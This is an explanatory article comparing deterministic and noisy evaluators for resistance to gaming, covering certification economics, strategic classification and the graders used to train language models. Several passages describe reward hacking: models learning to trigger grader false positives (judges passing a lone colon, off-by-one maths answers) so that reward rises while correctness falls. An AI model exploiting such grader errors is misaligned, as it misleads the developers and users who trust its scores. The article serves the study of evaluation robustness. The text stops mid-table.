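# Is a deterministic evaluator easier or harder to game than a noisy one?

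## What a deterministic evaluator is and what it means to game one

An evaluator is anything that gives a submission a score or a pass/fail verdict, such as a teacher marking essays, a body that certifies products, a program that checks answers, or an AI model that rates another model's output. An evaluator is deterministic if it gives the same submission the same result every time, even if that result is wrong. It is noisy if its result for the same submission can change. Gaming an evaluator means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Economists and computer scientists have studied which kind of evaluator is easier to game and reached different answers. The question now matters in artificial intelligence because developers train language models by automatically grading their outputs at large scale, and a model can learn whatever habits the evaluator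 wrongly rewards.

Suppose a student hands in 12,409 for a maths assignment whose correct answer is 12,408. If a panel of tired human readers marks it, one may spot the error and another may miss it. A fixed program that passes the answer once will pass it every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated graders, reports an audit of a real maths checker with this flaw, which accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

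A student who wants to pass without redoing the arithmetic can hand the panel the same sheet again and again until a careless reader lets it through. This is lottery-style exploitation, which relies on luck. Resubmitting the same sheet to the program is useless because the verdict cannot change, but a student who has found out that near misses pass can pass every time with a near miss. A trigger is a feature that makes an evaluator pass a submission regardless of its quality. Some triggers are far cruder than an off-by-one answer. Gupta and Joshi also describe AI judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

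A model can game an evaluator in this sense without intending to cheat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives mathematically the conditions under which training against a fixed but imperfect grader raises a model's reward while its answers become less correct, and the analysis does not depend on the model wanting to deceive anyone.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

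People who call a grader "objective" or "mechanical" may mean any of five properties. An evaluator can have any one of them without the other four.

| Property | Meaning | An evaluator with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same submission always gets the same verdict | An official who applies a secret, badly chosen checklist to the letter, to files picked at random |
| Accurate | Verdicts usually match true quality | A seasoned inspector who arrives unannounced, keeps her methods to herself and makes few mistakes, though different ones on a second visit |
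| Publicly known | Agents can read the rule in advance | A published but vague marking scheme that weary readers apply inconsistently in spot checks |
| Automated | A machine gives the verdict | An error-prone judge model with hidden instructions and random sampling switched on, run on occasional outputs |
| Predictable in timing | Agents know when the check will come | An annual inspection by whichever official is free, each with private and unreliable standards |

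An automated evaluator is easy to mistake for a deterministic one. A language model draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable fragment, so a judge model (a language model that grades) should always return the same verdict for the same input. That verdict could still be wrong every time, as with the colon. In practice, judge models running on cloud servers are not fully consistent even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and one question kept a flip rate of 50%.

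Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times each on identical inputs, at temperature zero and with the model version held constant. The steadiest judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least steady, Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed between 5% and 10%. The changes were concentrated on certain items. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of verdicts overall but around 40% on the items where it flipped any. Such a judge is close to deterministic for most submissions and close to a coin toss for a few borderline ones, so it may be open to both kinds of cheating.

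Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, attributes most of the variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change the result of a near tie. Engineers can remove the effect by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. Even without that fix, the server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of simultaneous requests always produces the same outputs. But a user sees only their own request, and the verdict on it can change with other people's traffic. Whether a grader counts as deterministic therefore depends on whether "the submission" means one request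 or the whole set.

Whether an evaluator is deterministic is also separate from whether its rule is known. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares two graders that each have only one of these properties. Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects know the rule and can spend effort or money to change how they appear to it. One grader settles on a single rule and conceals it, so it is deterministic but unknown. The other publishes several rules and the odds of each, then draws one afresh for every decision, so it is public but not deterministic. An agent might work out the concealed rule by watching enough decisions, but an agent who knows the published rules and odds still cannot tell which rule will be drawn.

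### Two ways of being wrong, and two sources of error

A false positive is a bad submission that passes, and a false negative is a good one that fails. Writing $r^*$ for the verdict that a perfect evaluator would give (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $\tilde r$ for the verdict that the real evaluator gives, Gupta and Joshi define the two error rates as

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

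The balance between false positives and false negatives varies a lot from grader to grader. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, one study in the survey found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model doing the same job wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. The rule-based checker's false negatives are often a matter of notation, as when it expects "1/2" and gets "0.5". They are a nuisance to honest agents but don't help anyone pass bad work, which requires a false positive.

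Errors can also be random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on the response's true quality, not on any other feature of the question or response. The standard model flips a fixed share of verdicts at random, so the error rates stay constant however the agent behaves. A systematic error is a function of the question and the response. For example, a grader might pass anything containing a certain keyword or fail correct answers in a certain format. The rate of systematic errors can change, because an agent may learn to produce the keyword or avoid the format.

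The same drift in human grading can produce random or systematic error, depending on the order in which work is graded. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks from a large American public university, with a main sample of about 10 million human-graded submissions. Submissions graded 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after controls for the student's record and background. Students whose work was graded late also asked for regrades more often, which suggests that the marking got worse and not merely stricter. If the order is random, this error is random, since anyone's work may come late. But Canvas, the course software, sorts submissions by surname unless the grader intervenes. Students whose surnames began with A had an average position of 8, and those with Z an average of 40, so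 the drift became a systematic error against students late in the alphabet. When graders worked backwards from Z, students early in the alphabet were disadvantaged instead.

Agents can exploit a systematic error only if it depends on something they are able and willing to change. If marks depend partly on a student's surname, for example, few students will change theirs to get a better mark.

Under these definitions, a deterministic evaluator's mistakes depend only on the submission, because nothing else can affect the verdict. They may still be impossible to learn, since a fixed rule's mistakes could be so scattered that knowing a thousand of them would not help to predict the next. A noisy evaluator can also be biased. Every reader on a panel may favor confident prose while they disagree at random about everything else, and adding readers would then average out the disagreement but not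 the bias.

### How graders train language models

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: a system tries things, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with human judgement. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally they let the first model, now called the policy, write answers to a large stock of prompts, and the reward model scores each one in place of a person. For every answer $a$ to a prompt $s$, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

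$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives that answer and $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Most versions also penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automated check of whether the answer is correct. Lambert gives two examples. For a question about the sum of the primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, the verifier runs the code and compares the results with known values. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples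 a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of roughly +1.7 and each failing one roughly −0.6. If one of the passes is a false positive, the wrong answer gets the same weight as the correct one. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

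The two methods use the same algorithms but get their scores from different sources. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, treats the clean division between them as a teaching device, since developers now mix several kinds of reward in one training run. Model-based verifiers blur the division further. A judge model that marks answers against a reference is a verifier in RLVR, but it has many of a reward model's weaknesses.

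### Average-score and best-score agents

Much of the disagreement about noise is over how an agent's scores are counted. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the average. Lambert gives the objective of policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, as expected return. In practice, this means the mean reward over a batch of sampled answers, so one lucky pass among a hundred failures barely changes it.

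In certification, often only the best result counts. A manufacturer may be able to test a product at several laboratories and show customers only the best result, and a candidate may be able to resit an exam without the failures going on record. Even with an accurate grader, an agent that wants the highest average score is indifferent between a submission that always scores 0.5 and one that scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, while an agent that wants the highest single score prefers the second if it has more than one attempt.

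Reinforcement learning has a best-score version too, though it remains the exception. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats expected reward as the established paradigm and cites a recent run of proposals to train for success in any of several attempts instead. *RSPO* (2025) states the general objective, known as max@k, as the expected value of

$$\max\{R(x, y_1), \ldots, R(x, y_k)\},$$

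the highest reward among $k$ answers to the same prompt $x$. It suits a model whose users will sample many answers and keep the top one. The change alters what earns credit. GRPO compares an answer with the average of its group, but under one formulation in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) an answer earns credit only for the amount by which it beats the best of the others.

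In max@k, the grader scores each of $k$ separate answers once. A certification client may instead resubmit the identical product. A deterministic evaluator gives that product the same verdict every time, so resubmitting it gains nothing, but submitting varied versions can still turn up one that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

These differences lead to three views of the original question. The first is that noise encourages gaming, because an agent that can retry may pass by luck where a consistent evaluator would always fail it. The second is that randomness deters gaming, because an agent can work toward meeting a fixed rule but gains less from that effort when it cannot know which rule will apply. The third, which draws on the work of Egashira and colleagues and of Gupta and Joshi, is that the outcome depends on whether the agent can learn to trigger the evaluator's errors, since purely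 random errors give training no pattern to reinforce.

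## The case that noise rewards repeated attempts

The strongest argument for determinism is that noise rewards agents who can keep resubmitting, and most of it is arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of retries

Let $q$ be the probability that a noisy evaluator passes a bad submission, and suppose that its errors on separate attempts are independent. The submission fails all of $k$ attempts with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the chance of at least one pass is

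$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If an evaluator wrongly passes 10% of bad work, a bad submission has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts and a 90% chance within 22. Good work also benefits from retries, but it has less to gain. Take 100 good products, 100 bad ones and an evaluator that errs 10% of the time in each direction. With one attempt each, about 90 good products and 10 bad ones pass, so about 90% of the products that pass are good. With ten attempts each, the evaluator is just as accurate on each attempt, but practically all the good products and about 65 bad ones pass, so only about 61% of the products that pass are good.

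Attempts usually cost something. If each one costs a fee $f$ and a pass is worth $V$, a single attempt at passing a bad product pays on average when

$$qV > f.$$

The same condition determines whether a whole campaign of attempts is profitable. A producer who keeps trying until the product passes needs $1/q$ attempts on average and pays $f/q$ in fees, so the campaign is profitable if $V > f/q$. Past failures don't change the odds of the next attempt, so a producer with enough money who had reason to try once has the same reason to try again. A fee therefore either keeps such producers out or lets them continue until they succeed.

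Evaluators that give scores have a similar problem. Suppose ten entries are equally good, and each score has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score will be about 15 points too high on average. With two entries the top score is just under 6 points too high, and with fifty it is about 22, so the first few extra entries bring most of the benefit.

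A deterministic evaluator removes all of these gains for an agent who resubmits the same thing. A producer who doesn't know how the rule will treat a bad product might still pay to submit it once, but has no reason to pay again. Ten identical entrants all get the same score, so picking the best of them gains nothing.

Averaging several graders achieves much of this without a fixed rule. If $m$ graders make independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Four graders would cut the 10-point error to 5 and the gain from picking the best of ten to about 8. For pass/fail verdicts, a majority vote of five independent graders who each err 10% of the time passes a bad submission less than 1% of the time, so at least one of ten attempts passes about 8% of the time instead of 65%.

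Averaging requires more evaluations, and it works only if the graders make different mistakes. AI judges often make the same ones. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges share, even when it is wrong. Voting lowered the highest achievable share of correct answers among those accepted on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

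### Who pays to be tested

*How to Price Imperfect Certification* (Mysliveček, 2008) works out what the entry condition does to a whole market, using organic food as the main example. Shoppers can't see whether food is organic, and growing it organically costs more. The certifier's test passes ordinary food with probability $q$ and fails organic food with the same probability. Both organic and ordinary farmers can apply, and every applicant pays the fee, pass or fail. Shoppers know what share of labelled products is genuine, but not which ones, and they pay accordingly.

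If the fee is low, ordinary farmers apply and some get through. This makes the label worth less to shoppers, and the price of labelled food settles at $f/q$, where an ordinary farmer just breaks even by applying. Only organic farmers apply once the fee is above

$$f^* = \frac{Aq}{2q^2 - 3q + 2},$$

where $A$ is the most that any shopper would pay for food known to be organic. With a 10% error rate, the threshold is about 6% of $A$, and with a 20% error rate it is about 14%. With a perfect test it is zero, so certification could be free and still attract no cheats. Below the threshold, the share of labelled food that is genuine works out to exactly $f/f^*$. If a certifier charges half the threshold fee, half of the food with its label is ordinary.

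In this model, noise attracts bad producers only when testing is too cheap. A high enough fee keeps them out, even if the test is no more consistent. But honest farmers pay the fee too, and those with the highest costs drop out as it rises, so total welfare is greatest at the lowest fee that keeps bad producers out. Competition between certifiers can therefore do harm by pushing fees below that level, even if the tests stay equally accurate. Mysliveček suggests refunding part of the fee to applicants who pass, or fining those who fail. Either would favour good producers, who pass more often.

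When false positives and false negatives are equally common and some bad producers apply, reducing false positives improves welfare more than reducing false negatives. If an organic farmer is wrongly rejected, the market loses a sale to the shopper who valued organic food least among those buying it, whereas a farmer wrongly certified as organic may sell to a shopper who valued it highly. A noisy eco-label can lower welfare even if it raises the share of green firms in a market.

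Sellers can benefit from repeated attempts even when no test is noisy, if their failures stay hidden. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, model sellers who are unsure how good their products are. A demanding certifier passes only high quality, and a lenient one passes anything acceptable. Repeating an audit always gives the same result, but sellers may still apply to the demanding certifier first and quietly move to the lenient one after a rejection. Academics do this with journals, and issuers of securities did it when they persuaded rating agencies not to publish ratings they disliked. The strategy is more attractive to patient sellers and to those whose rejections are unlikely to leak. It doesn't necessarily fool buyers, because if every seller tries the demanding certifier first, buyers can infer that any product with the lenient certificate has failed the demanding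 audit.

Requiring every rejection to be made public makes stepping down less attractive, and in some cases sellers give it up. Farhi and colleagues find that such a rule never makes sellers as a group worse off, but certifiers won't adopt it voluntarily because they would lose applicants. The rule can help or hurt buyers. Disclosure is even more effective against sellers who retry until they pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 10% of bad products and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, a bad product fails nine times in a row 39% of the time, and a good one about once in a billion, so a pass on the tenth attempt won't persuade buyers who can see the nine failures.

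Farhi and colleagues also consider fast certifiers that make mistakes. If these certifiers' false positives are perfectly correlated, a seller who fails with one has no reason to try another, so the group works like a single deterministic evaluator. If certifiers are each consistent but disagree with one another, a seller does have a reason to take the same product to each in turn. Mysliveček reports that the United States had 55 accredited certifiers for organic food in 2008, so a farmer could in principle have had 55 different chances even if each certifier had been perfectly consistent.

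### A laboratory market

In an experiment with 152 students in Vietnam, described in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) found that sellers bought fewer certificates when the certificates were less accurate. One would expect the opposite if sellers treated noisy certification as a lottery. The students traded in groups of two sellers and two buyers. In each round, each seller received a product of random quality, which the buyers couldn't see. The seller could pay between 10 and 25 units of the experiment's currency for a certificate, look at the result and choose whether to show it.

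In some sessions the certificate always showed the product's true quality. In others it showed the true quality with a probability between 50% and 90%, and otherwise showed a random number from the range of possible qualities. That range was 50 to 100 in some sessions and 80 to 100 in others.

| Average per round | Accurate, quality 50–100 | Noisy, quality 50–100 | Accurate, quality 80–100 | Noisy, quality 80–100 |
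|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers buying a certificate | 55% | 45% | 56% | 27% |
| Price asked | 63.59 | 75.27 | 60.28 | 78.73 |
| Seller's profit | 42.61 | 44.83 | 45.82 | 64.06 |
| Buyer's profit | 16.78 | 4.48 | 36.17 | 15.33 |

Noise raised sellers' profits in both markets, but the difference was statistically significant only where products were similar in quality. Yet sellers bought fewer certificates when the certificates were noisy. In the noisy sessions with the wider range of quality, 32% of sellers bought one at 50% accuracy and 52% at 90%. Sellers bought least at 50% accuracy, even though half the certificates were then random and a seller with a poor product had the best chance of getting one that overstated its quality.

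Shapiro and Vu attribute the extra profit to weaker price competition. When accurate certificates show that two products are nearly the same, the sellers have to undercut each other. Noisy certificates can make similar products look different, so sellers can charge more, which leaves buyers worse off.

This counts against the idea that noise attracts sellers simply by offering them a gamble. It is weaker evidence about retries, because sellers could hide a disappointing result but could buy only one certificate per round. In the market with the wider range, they withheld 14% of the noisy certificates they bought.

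### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

AI developers have had something closer to unlimited retries on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models by human votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site estimates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Because the number of votes is finite, every score depends partly on luck.

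Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private variants of a model on the site and published only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the role of luck by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, on LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one.

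How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their text reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 random errors averages 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so LMArena's figure implies an error of about 5 points per score. The confidence intervals for the two Aya-Vision copies were about 20 points either side. If these were the usual 95% intervals, the error was about 10 points, and the best of 50 would gain a little over 20. Luck alone therefore probably adds 10 to 25 points for a developer who tests 50 variants, which is far less than 100 but enough to overtake several models where scores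 are close.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as gaming. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the leaderboard's side, separates luck in the votes from real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Publishing the best of several variants is gaming if it was only the luckiest of equals, but not if it really is better. But a variant can also win votes by suiting voters' tastes without being more useful. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer can use private tests to search for variants with that kind of appeal, and reducing the noise in the votes wouldn't prevent this.

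Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Picking the best of three equally good variants gains about 0.85 standard deviations, compared with about 2 for the best of 27. LMArena preferred to retest the winner. The earlier selection doesn't bias new votes on a published model, so the model's score moves back towards its true level as they come in, though this can be slow. If the site weights old and new votes equally, a model selected on 3,000 votes keeps 60% of its lucky gain after another 2,000, the number LMArena proposed to collect before removing a "provisional" label.

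Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants privately. Arena marks the resulting score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, it completes the test and publishes the score.

A fixed set of questions with deterministic marking could have given the two Aya-Vision copies the same score, provided the models' answers didn't vary. But it wouldn't have stopped a developer from entering 27 different models and publishing the one that happened to suit the questions.

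### New answers to the same test

Deployed language models often get many attempts of this kind. A developer has a model write several answers to a question and uses a verifier to choose one to submit. The answers differ, so a deterministic verifier offers much less protection than it does when the same answer is resubmitted.

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and $\rho^+$ its false positive rate, as before. The chance that it accepts any given answer is then $s = \tau p + \rho^+(1-p)$. Iyengar shows that if the system samples $N$ independent answers and hands in one of the accepted ones at random, the chance that it hands in a correct answer is

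$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets is the retry formula again, giving the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the success rate can't exceed it. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With one sample, the system returns a correct answer 18% of the time and a wrong one 8% of the time. With ten samples, these figures rise to 66% and 29%. Drawing more samples can raise the success rate to at most 69%.

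The formula is the same for noisy and deterministic verifiers. A test suite that always accepts the same tenth of the possible wrong answers gives the same results as a judge that accepts each wrong answer with 10% probability. They differ only when the system submits the same answer again.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used unit tests, short programs that run code and check its output, to measure the problem. They had language models write many solutions to each programming problem, sometimes 200 or more, used the problems' original tests as the verifier, and then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. Solutions from weaker models passed the original tests but failed the larger set more often than those from stronger models. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with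 unlimited tries. When the researchers subtracted points for submitting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If a wrong solution lost more points than a correct one earned, a weak model could do best by making no attempts.

Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming problems that fixed tests accept a larger proportion of wrong solutions from stronger models than from weaker ones. Stronger models still do better overall because they write fewer wrong solutions.

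It is also hard to tell from a few attempts how well a verifier will work over many. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared taking the highest-scoring of a fixed number of answers with drawing answers until one scores above a set pass mark. The second method was more accurate for the same amount of computing, but with unlimited computing both reach the same accuracy. They proved that accuracy on each question depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts as the pass mark changes. In general, results with little computing don't reveal what will happen with a lot of it, so a developer who finds that a verifier works well when choosing among ten answers can't assume that it will when choosing among ten thousand.

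## The case that randomness deters gaming

Most of the agents described so far submitted what they had and hoped for a lucky verdict. An agent can also change its submission to suit the evaluator's rule. It gains most from this when the rule is fixed and known, and randomness can reduce the gain.

### A rule that applicants can see

Strategic classification models this as a game in which the evaluator moves first. The evaluator publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x)$ is the chance of acceptance for an applicant who presents feature $x$, such as an exam score. Each applicant can then present a different feature $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$. The change affects only appearances. A student who crams for an admissions test, for example, may get a higher score without becoming more likely to do well at university. If acceptance is worth 1, an applicant moves from $x$ to $x'$ only if

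$$f(x') - f(x) > c(x, x').$$

Under a deterministic rule, an applicant's chance of winning is either 0 or 1, so an applicant who crosses the threshold wins the whole prize. A randomised rule can raise that chance gradually as the score rises, in steps too small to justify the effort of gaming.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with applicants numbered from 1 to 100, where those at 50 or above are qualified. Each step up uses up a third of the value of acceptance. If the cutoff is 50, the unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 will climb to reach it. A cutoff of 52 stops them, because even the applicant at 49 would have to climb three steps, which would use up the full value of acceptance. The qualified applicants at 50 and 51 still climb, so the rule accepts exactly the right people, but those two lose 2/3 and 1/3 of the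 value of acceptance even though they were already qualified.

Braverman and Garg call this effort by qualified applicants the cost of strategy, and define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus that cost. Their example does not include a randomised rule, but one can be added. Suppose there is one applicant at each number, and the evaluator accepts nobody at 48 or below, the applicant at 49 with probability 1/3, the applicant at 50 with probability 2/3, and everyone at 51 or above. Each step from 48 to 51 adds 1/3 to the chance of acceptance and costs 1/3, so nobody moves.

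| Applicant | Qualified | Verdict with cutoff at 52 | Effort spent | Chance under randomised rule | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | No | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | No | Reject | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50 | Yes | Accept | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 51 | Yes | Accept | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | | 2/3 |

The cutoff makes no errors but causes 1 unit of wasted effort. The randomised rule is more efficient because it causes no wasted effort and its expected loss from errors is 2/3.

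Braverman and Garg proved that some rule that nobody games is always among the most efficient. From any published rule $f$ they construct another,

$$g(x) = \max_y \{ f(y) - c(x, y) \},$$

which gives each applicant the chance they could have reached under $f$, minus the cost of reaching it. Nobody gains by moving under $g$. Unqualified applicants get in no more often than before, and qualified applicants lose no more in their chance of acceptance than they save in effort, so efficiency cannot fall. The proof assumes that there is only one feature, that moving down is free, and that one large move never costs more than several small ones covering the same distance.

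The theorem also shows that no rule for the 100 applicants can have a loss below 2/3. If nobody is to move, the chances at 49 and 50 can differ by at most 1/3, so the expected errors on those two applicants add up to at least 2/3.

This comparison gives a unit of wasted effort the same weight as a wrong decision. If effort had less than two-thirds of that weight, the cutoff at 52 would be better. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy would also choose the cutoff, because the wasted effort falls on the applicants.

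Randomness can improve accuracy too, if the evaluator cannot set a stricter requirement. In Braverman and Garg's simplest case, half the applicants have feature 1 and half have feature 2. Only those at 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. There is no higher feature to require, so any fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or nobody and is right half the time. Now the evaluator instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1. Moving then gains exactly what it costs, so the applicants at 1 stay where they are, and accuracy rises to 75%. Braverman and Garg compare the limit on requirements to judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the evaluator has to require more of them, and eventually the study cannot hold the required number.

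A small chance of acceptance can also keep unqualified applicants from gaming the rule. In another of their examples, there are three features with equal numbers of applicants at each, and only those at 1 are unqualified. Acceptance is worth 1. Applicants lose nothing by moving from 1 to 2, but lose 0.9 by moving to 3 from either. A fixed rule cannot separate the applicants at 1 from those at 2, so it is right at most two-thirds of the time. The randomised rule accepts everyone who presents 3, nobody who presents 2, and 10% of those who present 1. The unqualified applicants stay at 1, since the certain acceptance at 3 would gain them another 0.9 but lose them 0.9 in moving. The qualified applicants at 2 have no chance of acceptance there, so they move to 3. The rule is right about 97% of the time, but a third of the applicants lose 0.9 by moving.

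All of this assumes one verdict per applicant. If the unqualified applicants in the two-feature case could apply five times for free and keep the best result, 97% of them would get in, and accuracy would fall from 75% to about 52%. An evaluator using a randomised rule therefore needs to limit attempts, or make one random draw per applicant and reuse it for every attempt.

### Keeping a promise to be random

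A randomised rule deters gaming only if applicants believe the evaluator will stick to it. When nobody games the rule, the evaluator sees everyone's true number and could accept those from 50 up. That would be right every time until applicants came to expect it, and then those at 48 and 49 would start raising their numbers again. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than the best deterministic one, the evaluator could do better still by abandoning it after applicants have responded.

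An evaluator probably has less reason to keep randomising when many evaluators share the same applicants, as universities do. Each university has little influence on how students prepare, and the others share the benefit of its randomising. In some places the law also requires identical decisions for applicants with identical records.

Commitment also matters when testing continues over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who can change the test at any moment during a worker's probation, while a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. An employer who can commit in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good or bad. An employer who cannot commit generally uses tests that produce only passes or only failures. That employer either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake.

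Braverman and Garg's remedy is to add noise to what the evaluator sees while keeping the rule deterministic. In the two-feature case, suppose that an unqualified applicant's record shows a 2 half the time by chance, while a qualified applicant's record always does. The evaluator accepts every 2 and is again right 75% of the time, but now has no better information to tempt it away from the rule. A regulator could do this by restricting what evaluators may look at. Some measurements are already noisy, such as an exam score that depends partly on how well the student slept.

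With bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, moving a distance $d$ raises the chance of passing a fixed cutoff by at most

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

If gaming costs more than this per unit of distance, nobody does it. Braverman and Garg use this to compare two equally qualified groups with different gaming costs. Without noise, the best cutoff is higher for the group with lower costs. An evaluator who must use one cutoff for both sets it closer to the larger group's ideal, so the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its gaming costs are higher or lower. Enough noise stops both groups from gaming and makes decisions equally accurate for both.

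Noise also hides real differences between applicants, so it can easily lose more accuracy than it saves. Braverman and Garg show that it can still increase accuracy overall, using an example with two groups of equal size, one of which must spend ten times as much to game. In that example, the part of accuracy that depends on the rule rises by only about 4%.

Ordinary random error deters gaming in the same way, but weakly. If a grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, an agent who disguises bad work as good raises the chance of a pass from 10% to 90%. The disguise is then worth 80% of the prize, whereas with an error-free grader it would be worth the full prize. This deters only agents for whom the disguise takes effort worth between 80% and 100% of the prize, and it adds errors to everyone else's grades. The randomised rule for the 100 applicants does better because it is random only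 at 49 and 50, where a small difference in the chance of acceptance is enough to stop people from moving.

### Mixing two rules

Braverman and Garg's results cover a single feature. Geary and Gouk allow any number of features and any family of classifiers, and their evaluator draws from a published set of rules. They first show that the best randomised classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one. A deterministic classifier is a distribution that puts all its weight on one classifier, so an evaluator who may choose any distribution still has every deterministic option.

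Their next result gives the exact condition for a fifty-fifty mixture to be strictly better. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ once agents have responded to it, which they call its strategic risk. Let $R^*$ be the lowest such rate for any single classifier, and $R(Q)$ the rate for an equal mixture $Q$ of $f$ and $f'$ once agents have responded to the mixture. The mixture beats every single classifier if and only if

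$$R(f) + R(f') - 2R(Q) > \big(R(f) - R^*\big) + \big(R(f') - R^*\big).$$

The left side is twice the amount by which the mixture improves on the average of its two parts. The right side is how far those parts fall short of the best single classifier. The condition follows from the definitions by rearranging terms, so it doesn't explain when mixing helps.

Geary and Gouk sort agents by what gaming would cost them. Suppose a lender applies rule A or rule B with equal odds, and a loan is worth \$2,000 to an applicant, so a 50% chance of one is worth \$1,000. Choosing the rule at random can change an applicant's behaviour in three ways.

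| Mechanism | Cost to pass A | Cost to pass B | Cost to pass both | Response to A or B alone | Response to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | \$600 | \$800 | \$2,500 | Games either rule and gets the loan | Games A for a 50% chance |
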